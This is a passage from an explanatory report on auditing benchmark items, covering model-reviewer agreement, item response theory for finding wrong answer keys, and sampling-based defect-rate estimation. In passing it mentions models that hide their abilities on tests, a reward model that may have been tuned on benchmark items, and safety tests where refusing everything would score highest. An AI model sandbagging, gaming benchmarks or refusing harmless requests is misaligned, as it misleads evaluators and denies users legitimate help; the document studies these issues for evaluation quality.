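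Either figure shows only that four models, asked for a general rating, mostly gave these questions high marks. The average of 4.08 can't be read as a defect rate, because it could come from 23% of the ratings being 1s and the rest 5s. The researchers did not have experts rate the same questions, nor did they plant defective ones among them, so nobody knows whether these models would have given a bad question a lower mark. In the earlier study of school questions, the models often failed to do so.

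As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 rated the correctness of the benchmark's answers 4.03 out of 5 on average, but when it answered the questions itself, it matched the key exactly on only 54.6% of them. These questions can have several correct options and an exact match requires all of them, so many of the mismatches may be GPT-5.5's own mistakes. But approval from a reviewer that often cannot reach the key itself is weak evidence that the key is right. Xiao and colleagues could have used the models' answers to choose which questions an expert should check.

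Similar averages also don't show that the models agreed on individual questions, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. Such agreement can be very low. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models labeled medical advice from chatbots on points such as whether it told the patient to see a doctor. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.118. One pair agreed on 97.6% of answers about whether the advice suggested tests or a specialist, yet had a kappa of 0 because both models almost always answered no.

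The three models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and were labelling advice, so the result does not predict how the four larger models would agree on test items. It does show why a study should report agreement item by item. Low agreement does not make a panel useful either. One of the three models labelled nearly every answer as recommending a visit to a doctor, and such a model adds disagreement but hardly any information.

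### Making reviewers more independent

A team can try to reduce shared errors by choosing reviewers from different model families, or by giving them different procedures or information. Three studies measured how model family affects the correlation between reviewers' errors. One of them, *SynthAVE* (2026), used 21 judges to check AI-generated labels for products. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formula above for a panel of five reviewers.

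| Study | r, same family | r, different families | Five from one family count as | Five from different families count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Using judges from different model families helps, but at best it adds the equivalent of half a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues found an even less consistent effect, with judges from the same family having more correlated errors on one dataset and less correlated errors on another. Asking one model repeatedly is the worst choice, with a correlation of 0.68 in Liu's experiments.

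Mixing strong and weak models makes a larger difference. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The added independence did not always improve accuracy. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

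Changing the prompt does little to make judges' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were as closely correlated across prompt styles as within them. In Kohli's study, rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Statistical methods for combining votes could not make up for the lack of independence. The best stable method, the Dawid and Skene model described earlier, closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On one dataset it did worse than a simple majority vote.

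New information is more promising because it can reveal faults that no reviewer could see before, as test results did in the audits described earlier. Evidence against an agreed answer can also help. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The model then searched a medical library for evidence against its answer and answered again with that evidence. Across the experiments, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning sign, although the model kept most of its wrong answers.

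## Finding bad items from the pattern of responses

Strong models should match a correct key more often than weak ones, so an item is suspect if they match its key less often, however many models match it overall. In one problem derived from GSM8K, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options, and the key is 150. Of the 114 models that answered this question, the stronger ones were less likely to choose 150. A program can find such items from a table of right and wrong responses before anyone reads the items. Exam boards have long used the same kind of analysis on students' responses.

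### Correlation with the rest of the test

The simplest statistic is the item-total correlation, which compares the models' marks on one item, counted as 1 or 0, with their total scores. The total usually leaves out the item itself, because the item would otherwise be compared partly with its own mark. Here are three invented items that five invented models answered:

| Score on the other items | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Correlation |
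|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 0.87 |
| Item B | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 0 |
| Item C | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −0.87 |

Item A behaves as a sound item should. Item B doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous or its scorer is inconsistent. Item C probably has an incorrect answer key.

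*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports this statistic for 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two. MMLU-Pro, the harder version, had a smaller share of questions with low correlations, but it still had some, even though experts had reviewed them.

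### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the total score with an estimate of each model's ability, and describes each item by a curve showing how the chance of a correct response changes with ability. The curves use the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. There are four common versions, each adding one number per item:

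| Version | Chance of a correct response | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | σ(θ − b) | Ability θ and difficulty b |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | σ(a(θ − b)) | Discrimination a |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | Lower asymptote c |
| Four-parameter (4PL) | c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | Upper asymptote d |

In the first two versions, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Low discrimination often comes from guessing, ambiguous wording or irrelevant complexity, according to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which describes a dataset of students' answers. The lower asymptote is the chance of success that very weak models approach, such as 0.25 when they guess among four options. The upper asymptote is the chance that very strong models approach, which is normally close to 1 but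 can be a little lower if even the best test-takers make careless slips.

A program estimates abilities and item parameters together by searching for the values that make the observed table of responses most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the program usually sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

The upper asymptote is the most useful parameter for finding wrong keys. Take an item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, and compare a weak model (θ = −1) with a strong one (θ = 2):

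| Upper asymptote | Weak model matches the key | Strong model matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| d = 0 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

When d = 1, the item behaves normally. When d = 0, weak models still match the key about as often as they would by guessing, but strong models almost never do, because they consistently give a different answer.

### Why sound items should not correlate negatively

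Truong and colleagues derive their method from the common practice of reporting a single total score. A total is an adequate summary only if it contains all the information in the responses about ability. Suppose two models give the same responses except that the first gets item j right and item k wrong, while the second does the reverse. Their totals are equal, so if the total is adequate, this difference can't be evidence that one model is more able. The odds of success on j must then be the same multiple of the odds on k at every level of ability. When this holds for every pair of items, the curves relating ability to the probability of success all have the same shape and differ only in difficulty, which is the Rasch model.

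In that model, the chance of success on every item rises with ability. If responses to different items are otherwise independent, any two items must have a covariance of at least zero across models:

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ, pₖ) ≥ 0

If a test measures a single ability and the chance of success on each item rises with that ability, each item must correlate positively with the total. 2PL curves meet the second condition as long as every discrimination is positive. A clearly negative correlation means either that the item is faulty or that one total can't summarise the test.

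Truong and colleagues applied this reasoning to nine benchmarks, using the responses of 40 to 91 models to each. They ranked the items by their average correlation with the others and had experts read the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. In GSM8K, an expert using the method found 16 invalid questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. The method also flagged a Thai exam question about the number of nouns in a passage. The answer is seven, but the options are 4, 5, 6, 3 and 8, probably because text-recognition software misread the Thai numeral 7 as the similar-looking 3.

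Invalid items become rarer further down the list. When Truong and colleagues tested three such statistics on GSM8K, each found many of the 88 known invalid questions early on and then found new ones much more slowly. The statistics also flagged different questions, and none found all 88. A high success rate among the first 50 is therefore a poor guide to how many invalid items remain.

A model can read the flagged items first to save the experts' time. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 each question, its answer key and several models' responses, and o1 returned a verdict with a short reason for a person to check. They report 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions. But only about 30 of those questions were invalid, so even one false flag would have lowered precision to 97% or less. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Also, most of the faults were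 grading errors, which are easy to recognise once the reviewer sees the rejected responses.

### Comparing two explanations of the same responses

The largest search for wrong keys by this method comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, who also found the apple problem. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Some items were ordinary multiple-choice questions. Others asked which of several responses to a prompt was best. The method has three steps:

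1. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which marks correlated reasonably well (above 0.2) with accuracy on the rest of the same subset.
2. Hold those abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with an upper asymptote of 1 and once with 0, choosing the best a, b and c each time.
3. Compare how probable the observed responses are under the two curves, and flag the item if the curve with an upper asymptote of 0 explains them better.

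In the worked example, suppose the weak model matches the key and the strong one doesn't. With d = 1, the probability of this result is 0.34 × 0.013, or about 0.005. With d = 0, it is about 0.22, which is 48 times as high. Two responses are weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over a large panel.

Estimating d directly and looking for low values would be simpler, but nearly all the estimates were close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to rank items within each group. The fitting program could also return a poor solution. It estimated d at 0.73 for one mislabelled item, although the comparison of the two curves clearly favoured 0.

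The comparison was more precise than the alternatives, but some simple rules came close:

| Ranking method | Mislabelled items in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 95.0% |
| How often the ten strongest models miss the key | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 88.0% |
| How often all models miss the key | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in a 2PL model | 72.5% |

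Counting the misses of all models is a much worse way to find bad items than counting only those of the ten strongest, because it mixes hard items with mislabelled ones. A team without a statistician could start by reading the items its best models get wrong.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, also found that simple statistics do well. They measured the probability that a method ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random sound one. An item's plain correlation with the rest of the test scored 0.87 on both GSM8K and a set of five MMLU subjects, while 2PL discrimination scored 0.87 and 0.84. Their own statistic, which averages how well success on one item predicts success on each of the others, scored 0.87 and 0.86. On high-school mathematics, however, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the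 plain correlation.

Land and Bikel's comparison flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of unflagged items. Precision was 93% in the first half of the list of flagged items, which implies about 69% in the second half. But 3% of the unflagged items is about 550 items, so the method found only a little over half of the mislabelled or subjective items.

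These percentages depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which was given other models' arguments for and against each key. The 95% figure also leaves out items that GPT-5.4 labelled subjective. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may then wrongly label it bad. Land and Bikel got almost the same ranking after removing GPT-5.4 from the panel, but this doesn't rule out errors that it shares with the other models. They also read the most strongly flagged items themselves, except those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that the labels were often right, but that GPT-5.4 sometimes labelled a key correct when they would have called the item subjective.

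Many of the flagged items were built automatically, so the results are relevant to AI-written tests. For RM-Bench, a test of models that judge responses, GPT-4o wrote good answers and a model then added factual errors to produce bad ones. Sometimes the added error had no effect, leaving two equally good answers. The benchmark also pairs very short "good" answers with detailed "bad" ones to test whether judges favor style over substance. Some of the short answers were useless. One prompt asked for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "good" answer only restated the task in a sentence, while the "bad" answer contained working code. In the chat subset built from such pairs, the method flagged 32% of the items it examined, compared with less than 1% of the GSM8K questions.

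### How many models a panel needs

Small panels produce misleading correlations by chance. Suppose an item's true correlation with the rest of the test is 0.3. By a standard approximation, a panel of 7 models will give it a negative correlation about 27% of the time, while a panel of 60 will do so only about 1% of the time. Land and Bikel measured the effect by thinning out their panel while keeping its range of ability. The table shows how many of the top 100 items were mislabelled:

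| Models | Comparison of the two curves | Misses by the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

The simpler rule does as well with 15 models and better with 7, but the comparison favors it because it still ranks models by abilities estimated from the full panel. Smaller test sets would also give lower percentages. Land and Bikel picked the top 100 from more than 19,000 items. A set of 300 new items might contain only 15 defective ones, so most of any top 100 would be sound.

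Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, and updating the set every quarter. On GSM8K, precision in the top 50 rose as they added models, organisations, larger models and newer ones. Variety matters because models that share errors add less information than the same number of independent models. Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two models' marks had a correlation of 0.8 or more. They still consider the 114 models equivalent to fewer independent test-takers, so their results are less certain than the statistical fit implies.

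### What response patterns miss

If every model gets an item right, or every model gets it wrong, the item can't correlate with anything. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items before fitting because all the models except the specialised reward models gave the same answer. That answer matched the key on all but 27 items. The researchers read those 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be subjective. One item asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools, and its key rates a vague statement about school safety above a response that points out that the question makes no sense. Any team that uses response statistics should therefore list the items that no model gets right and read them separately. Items that every model gets right are harder to deal with, because there are usually too many to read and a few may have a wrong key that matches every model's answer.

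A wrong key can also go undetected when strong models match it more often than weak ones, perhaps because they share the misconception behind it or saw it in training. One model in Land and Bikel's panel, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78% of the flagged keys on tests that ask for the best response, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included those items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A panel with many such models would make wrong keys look correct.

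The opposite error, flagging a sound question, can happen when a wrong answer is tempting. Weak models may guess among all the options while stronger ones choose the tempting one, so the stronger models get the question right less often. Land and Bikel attribute six flags in GPQA to this. They treated all 165 of its questions as sound because experts had written and validated them. But one of the six asks which of several mistakes in genomics are the "most common" sources of errors that are hard to spot. The answer key lists two mistakes, while the alternative that models chose most often lists three. The models may have fallen for a tempting option, or the key may be debatable, and only someone who knows the field can decide.

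Faults that affect all models equally are also hard to detect. Suppose an overspecified test rejects half of all correct solutions, whichever model wrote them. On an item with a = 2, b = 0 and no guessing, the weak and strong models from the worked example would succeed 6% and 49% of the time, instead of 12% and 98%. Success still rises with ability, so the item just looks hard. A weak test that raises every model's score a little is also hard to detect.

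The statistics can also flag sound items if a test measures several abilities. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items. Two models had total scores only 14 apart, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. On a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, one model got all 122 "yes" items right and all 128 "no" items wrong, as if it always answered "yes". Another did the reverse. In a panel full of such models, "yes" items and "no" items would correlate negatively even if every answer key were correct.

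Hardy and colleagues recommend analysing each topic separately when a test covers several. How items group together can also show that a test measures something other than what it was meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of a deduction task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, which asks which animal another animal fears. When a program grouped the items by the pattern of models' responses, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals each model tended to name, not just on its ability to deduce, which can happen even when no single item is defective.

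### Behavioural items

Tests of behaviour are especially likely to combine opposing tendencies. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Most of the benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, but OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods.

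A single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation in the models' results across the eight benchmarks. Three abilities, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Results on two tests of refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with results on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of answering harmless requests.

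In a combined safety test made up mostly of harmful requests, sound items about harmless requests would correlate negatively with the total, so a filter for negative correlations would remove them. A model that refuses everything would then get the highest score on the remaining test. To avoid this, a team can analyse each behaviour separately, or reverse the marks on the over-refusal items so that a higher score always means stricter refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used IRT to shorten safety tests and to detect models that hide their abilities, so their study doesn't measure how well the method finds defective behavioural items.

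Truong and colleagues searched for such defects in the safety test AIR-Bench, with one of its original authors as reviewer. They found prompts that slang had made ambiguous, as well as uneven grading. One rubric accepted generic advice on digitising business records as long as it included a brief suggestion to consult a professional, while prompts about diabetes in pregnancy had very strict rubrics even though the prompts were cut off.

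The scorer for a behavioural item is often a model or a similarity measure, which adds noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the marks changed on a median of 2.8% of the items in a benchmark scored by a classifier. On TruthfulQA, where the scorer measures how similar a response is to reference answers, the marks changed on 25%. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so when a correlation is low, the fix may be a better scorer rather than a new prompt.

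Estimates of discrimination can be unstable even with a fairly large panel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%. Estimates are probably just as unstable for the items with the lowest discrimination, which are the ones to examine when searching for defects.

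Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the 4PL model never described their data better than the 2PL model, but they estimated up to about 5,000 item parameters at once from around 170 models, which made the 4PL fits unreliable. Their finding is compatible with Land and Bikel's results, because Land and Bikel fitted one item at a time with abilities held fixed, and used the upper asymptote only to choose between two explanations.

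### New items have no responses

A team that has just generated 1,000 items has no responses to analyse. A panel of 60 models would have to produce 60,000 responses. That would cost $600 at a cent per response, but $60,000 for agent tasks at a dollar per run, which is far more than having a model read each item. For established benchmarks, most of this cost is already paid, because evaluations produce the responses anyway. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The archive can help a team audit or choose existing items, but not check new ones.

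Exam designers have the same problem, and collecting responses costs them more. *FoundationalASSIST* estimates its item parameters from 1.7 million student responses and leaves out items with fewer than 50. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) fits a 2PL model to students' answers to AI-written exams. It makes better use of limited data by pooling information across items, which pulls the estimate for an item with few responses toward the average. This makes the estimates more stable but can hide a bad item that few people have answered.

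Some researchers try to predict an item's parameters from its text. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that such methods have given promising difficulty estimates in several subjects. Another approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) points out that embeddings can identify the main trait a questionnaire item measures but may not separate it well enough from related traits.

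Other researchers simulate the test-takers. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer as a student of a given ability would. They generated thousands of answers, had another model score them and fitted an IRT model to the results. This predicted difficulty better than other methods on two sets of real student responses. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) uses models without extra training and finds that the ones weaker at mathematics simulate students better, apparently because strong models have trouble making realistic mistakes.

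These methods estimate how hard a question will be for students, not whether it is defective. The wording of the apple problem makes it look easy whether the key is 240 or 150. A simulated panel is also limited to what the model behind it has learned, so if that model would give the wrong key as its answer, its simulated top students will too. If the model can answer correctly, asking it once takes less compute than simulating a thousand students. Predicted difficulty might still help once a few real models have responded, since an item that looks easy but that strong models get wrong is worth checking.

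A team could save work more directly by reusing model abilities that are already known. Land and Bikel's method holds abilities fixed while it fits each item, so the team could take them from an established test of the same skill and give its new items to perhaps 15 models, from weak to strong. This only works if the old test ranks models as the new one should. A ranking from mathematics problems may poorly predict which models handle refunds well, and sound refund tasks could then look defective.

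## Checking a small sample by hand

Running items, reading them with a model and studying responses all find defects, but none shows how many remain. In a random audit, people check items drawn at random and use the share that are defective to estimate the share in the whole set.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a team checks 60 random items and finds no defects. The true defect rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p = 3/n. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 items, the bound is about 5%. If the rate were 5% or more, at most one audit in twenty would find no defects.

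Good sets often fail such an audit. A set with a 2% defect rate has only a 30% chance of passing a 60-item sample with no defects. A team that insists on a clean sample will reject most sets of this quality, although they are well under the 5% limit.

When the sample does contain defects, the team needs a range for the true rate. A method that works for small counts is the Wilson interval. For x defects among n items, its 95% limits are

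(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

For 6 defects in 30 items, the 95% Wilson interval is 23.4% ± 13.9 points, or about 10% to 37%. An exact but more cautious method gives 8% to 39%. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 6% to 34% here, but it fails when the sample has no defects because the range then has zero width. Thirty items are too few to measure the defect rate well, but they are enough to show that this set needs repair.

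Measuring a low rate precisely takes many more. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of two percentage points requires checking about 456 items. At two hours per item, as in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, this would take more than 900 hours. A margin of one point would require four times as many items, about 1,825.

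The size of the set affects the number of checks much less. The formula assumes a very large set, and a smaller one needs somewhat fewer checks, about 436 for 10,000 items and 314 for 1,000.

### Why flagged items cannot give the rate

A team with limited time will want people to read the most suspicious items first. This finds more defects per hour, but the share of those items that are defective is the precision of the flags, not the defect rate of the whole set.

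Suppose a model reviewer flags 100 of 1,000 items, and an expert reads them all and confirms 60 defects. The defect rate is 6% if the other 900 items are all sound, but it could be much higher. To estimate it, the expert also reads 90 randomly chosen unflagged items and finds 2 defects. Each of these 90 items represents ten unflagged items, so the 2 defects represent 20.

| | Items | Checked | Defects found | Each represents | Estimated defects |
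|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 62 | | 80 |

The estimated defect rate is 8%. Dividing the 62 defects by the 190 checked items would give 33%, which is too high because the expert read every flagged item but only a tenth of the others. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged items, where the expert found 2 defects in the 90 checked. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.6% to 7.7%, which puts the defect rate for the whole set between about 6.6% and 13%.

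The same correction works for any sampling plan that gives every item a known, nonzero chance of selection. The team counts each defect as 1 divided by its item's chance of selection, adds up the results and divides by the size of the set. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro can't be reweighted this way, because the tasks that its first filter passed had no chance of selection.

### Bad batches and stratified samples

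A low overall defect rate can hide a bad batch. Suppose a set of 1,000 items includes 40 from one generator, and 12 of those 40 are defective. The other 960 items have no defects. The overall defect rate is only 1.2%, and a random sample of 60 items has a 47% chance of containing no defects. Even if the sample did contain one, it would be little evidence of a problem with that generator. But checking ten random items from that generator gives a 98% chance of finding at least one defect.

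In stratified sampling, the team divides the items into groups, or strata, for example by generator, topic or item type, and checks a random sample from each. If stratum h has Nₕ of the N items and a sampled defect rate of pₕ, the estimated overall rate is the weighted average Σ(Nₕ/N)pₕ. The team can sample small strata more heavily, because the weights correct for this.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, checked samples from three sets of Korean speech questions by hand. For the first two sets, AI agents translated English questions and a speech program read them aloud. The third set, KMMAU, contains questions about real Korean recordings. The researchers drew 20 items from each of nine parts of KVoiceBench and three parts of KOpenAudioBench, and 30 items for each of the four methods used to create KMMAU, 360 in total. Two bilingual annotators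 who had not helped build the sets independently judged whether each item gave enough evidence to determine the intended answer. An item counted as answerable only if both said yes. Of the 353 items with complete labels, 91.2% were answerable.

| Set | How the researchers made the items | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| KVoiceBench | Translated from English | 164 of 178 (92%) |
| KOpenAudioBench | Translated from English | 49 of 57 (86%) |
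| KMMAU | By rule, from data about the speakers | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| KMMAU | By rule, from transcripts | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| KMMAU | By a language model, with human review | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| KMMAU | By people | 26 of 29 (90%) |

Of the four kinds of KMMAU item, those made from data about the speakers, such as their age, did best, with no defects in 29 items. By the rule of three, their true defect rate could still be as high as about 10%. If all four kinds were equally good, all nine failures would fall among the other three kinds by chance about 7% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at most. Items that a model wrote and people reviewed were about as good as items that people wrote themselves.

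The 91.2% is the rate in the sample, not in the 12,345 released items, because the researchers drew equal numbers of items from parts of different sizes. Weighting the three audited parts by size gives 90.8%, which is close because their rates are similar. The audit covers only three of KOpenAudioBench's four parts, so it gives no estimate for the fourth.

The rule for combining the two annotators' labels affects the result more than sampling error does. Kim and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count every disagreement as a failure, but a fault that both annotators overlook still counts as a success. The published agreement rate implies that the annotators disagreed on 28 items and both rejected only 3. The share of unanswerable items is therefore 8.8% if one objection is enough to reject an item, but 0.8% if both annotators must object. Sampling error gives a range of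 roughly 6% to 12% around the first figure. A team should decide before the audit starts how to settle disagreements. Ideally, a third person would examine the disputed items.

### Hiding the existing verdict

An auditor who sees the answer key or a model's verdict first may be swayed by it, as models marking physics answers were by false solutions. A blinded audit hides this information until the auditor has recorded a judgement. KMMAU used strict blinding for items that people wrote or reviewed. One annotator prepared an item, and another answered it from the audio alone. They kept the item only if the second annotator chose the intended answer and found no other option defensible.

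Wang (2026) used a blind human check to test the automated labels in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of whether models know their own limits. Language models wrote the questions, and other models verified them. One author then labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden, and compared the two sets of labels afterwards. Wang attributes 40 disagreements to errors in extracting an answer from a model's response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a genuine labelling error. The reported genuine error rate is therefore 1 in 420, or 0.24%.

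That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a scorer that misreads a response can give it the wrong mark, so the extraction errors may matter just as much to the scores. The auditor was also no longer blind at the most important step, since deciding whether a disagreement was a genuine error meant looking at both labels. As one of the benchmark's authors, the auditor had an interest in the outcome. An outsider could make this second judgement without knowing which label came from the program.

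The sample also covers the experiments unevenly. The audit included all 220 items from one experiment, which produced 35 of the extraction errors, but only 25 items from each of two others. The labels matched on all 25 items in both cases, but by the rule of three, the disagreement rate in each could still be as high as about 12%. In a second blinded audit, five raters labeled 600 items. All five agreed on 85.5% of them, so one auditor's labels can't be taken as the truth for every item.

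Besides hiding the answer key, teams can mix the flagged and unflagged items together and remove the names of the generators, which takes almost no effort. Otherwise, auditors may look harder for faults in items they know were flagged, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the person checking an item is always right. Suppose instead that reviewers catch only 70% of defects and never flag a sound item. If they flag none of 60 items, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of items they would flag, so the defect rate could be as high as 5%/0.7, or 7.1%.

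The general correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. It uses the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer does not flag (one minus the false-flag rate). Flags come from defective items that the reviewer catches and sound items that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

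Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model reviewer flags 12% of 10,000 items, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. The raw figure is too high because false flags outnumber missed defects. With this reviewer, the raw figure would be too low if more than 20% of items were defective. If the reviewer flagged fewer than 5% of items, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong or that the flag rate was low by chance.

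*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to models that grade answers, and includes the uncertainty in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the team measured these on 50 items known to be defective and 100 known to be sound. The 95% margin around the 9.3% estimate is then about 5.4 percentage points, even though the model reviewed 10,000 items. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the 100 sound items, because when most items are sound, a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the expected number of false flags. The paper's rule for dividing the labels between the two groups would assign nearly four sound items to each defective one here.

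If people label a random sample of items, they can estimate the defect rate directly from those labels. Using the same labels to correct a model's estimate can be less accurate than ignoring the model. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the correction gives a smaller variance than the labels alone. At a defect rate of 5%, a model with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both for the correction to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

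The smaller the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, the more errors in the inputs distort the estimate. In the example it is 0.75, so a two-point error in the specificity moves the estimate by about 2.4 points. If the reviewer's sensitivity were 30%, the denominator would be 0.25 and the same error would move the estimate by about 7 points.

Such errors are likely when a team reuses error rates from another set of items. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A team comparing two generators' defect rates could make the same mistake, because a reviewer may find one generator's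 defects easier to spot. Aggarwal and Hu's reviewers, for example, were much more sensitive on one set of coding tasks than on another. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model and reporting the difference.

### Using a few human labels to correct many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. A model reviews every item, and people label a random sample of the same set. The estimate is

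rate = model's flag rate on the other items + average (human label − model label) on the sample

where a label is 1 for "defective" and 0 for "sound". The second term measures how far the model's flag rate is from the human one, and adding it removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. With N items that only the model has labelled and n that people have labelled too, the variance is

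Var(model label)/N + Var(human label − model label)/n

The first part is tiny when N is large. The second is small if the model rarely disagrees with people.

Suppose a team has 10,000 items and people label 200 of them:

| | Person finds a defect | Person finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Model does not flag | 4 | 174 | 178 |
| Total | 19 | 181 | 200 |

The model flags 12% of the other 9,800 items as defective. In the 200-item sample, the model missed 4 defects found by hand and flagged 7 items that the hand check did not. Correcting for this lowers the estimate by (7 − 4)/200 = 1.5 percentage points, which gives an estimated defect rate of 10.5%. The variance is 0.1056/9,800 + 0.0548/200, or about 0.00028. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which is 3.3 percentage points.

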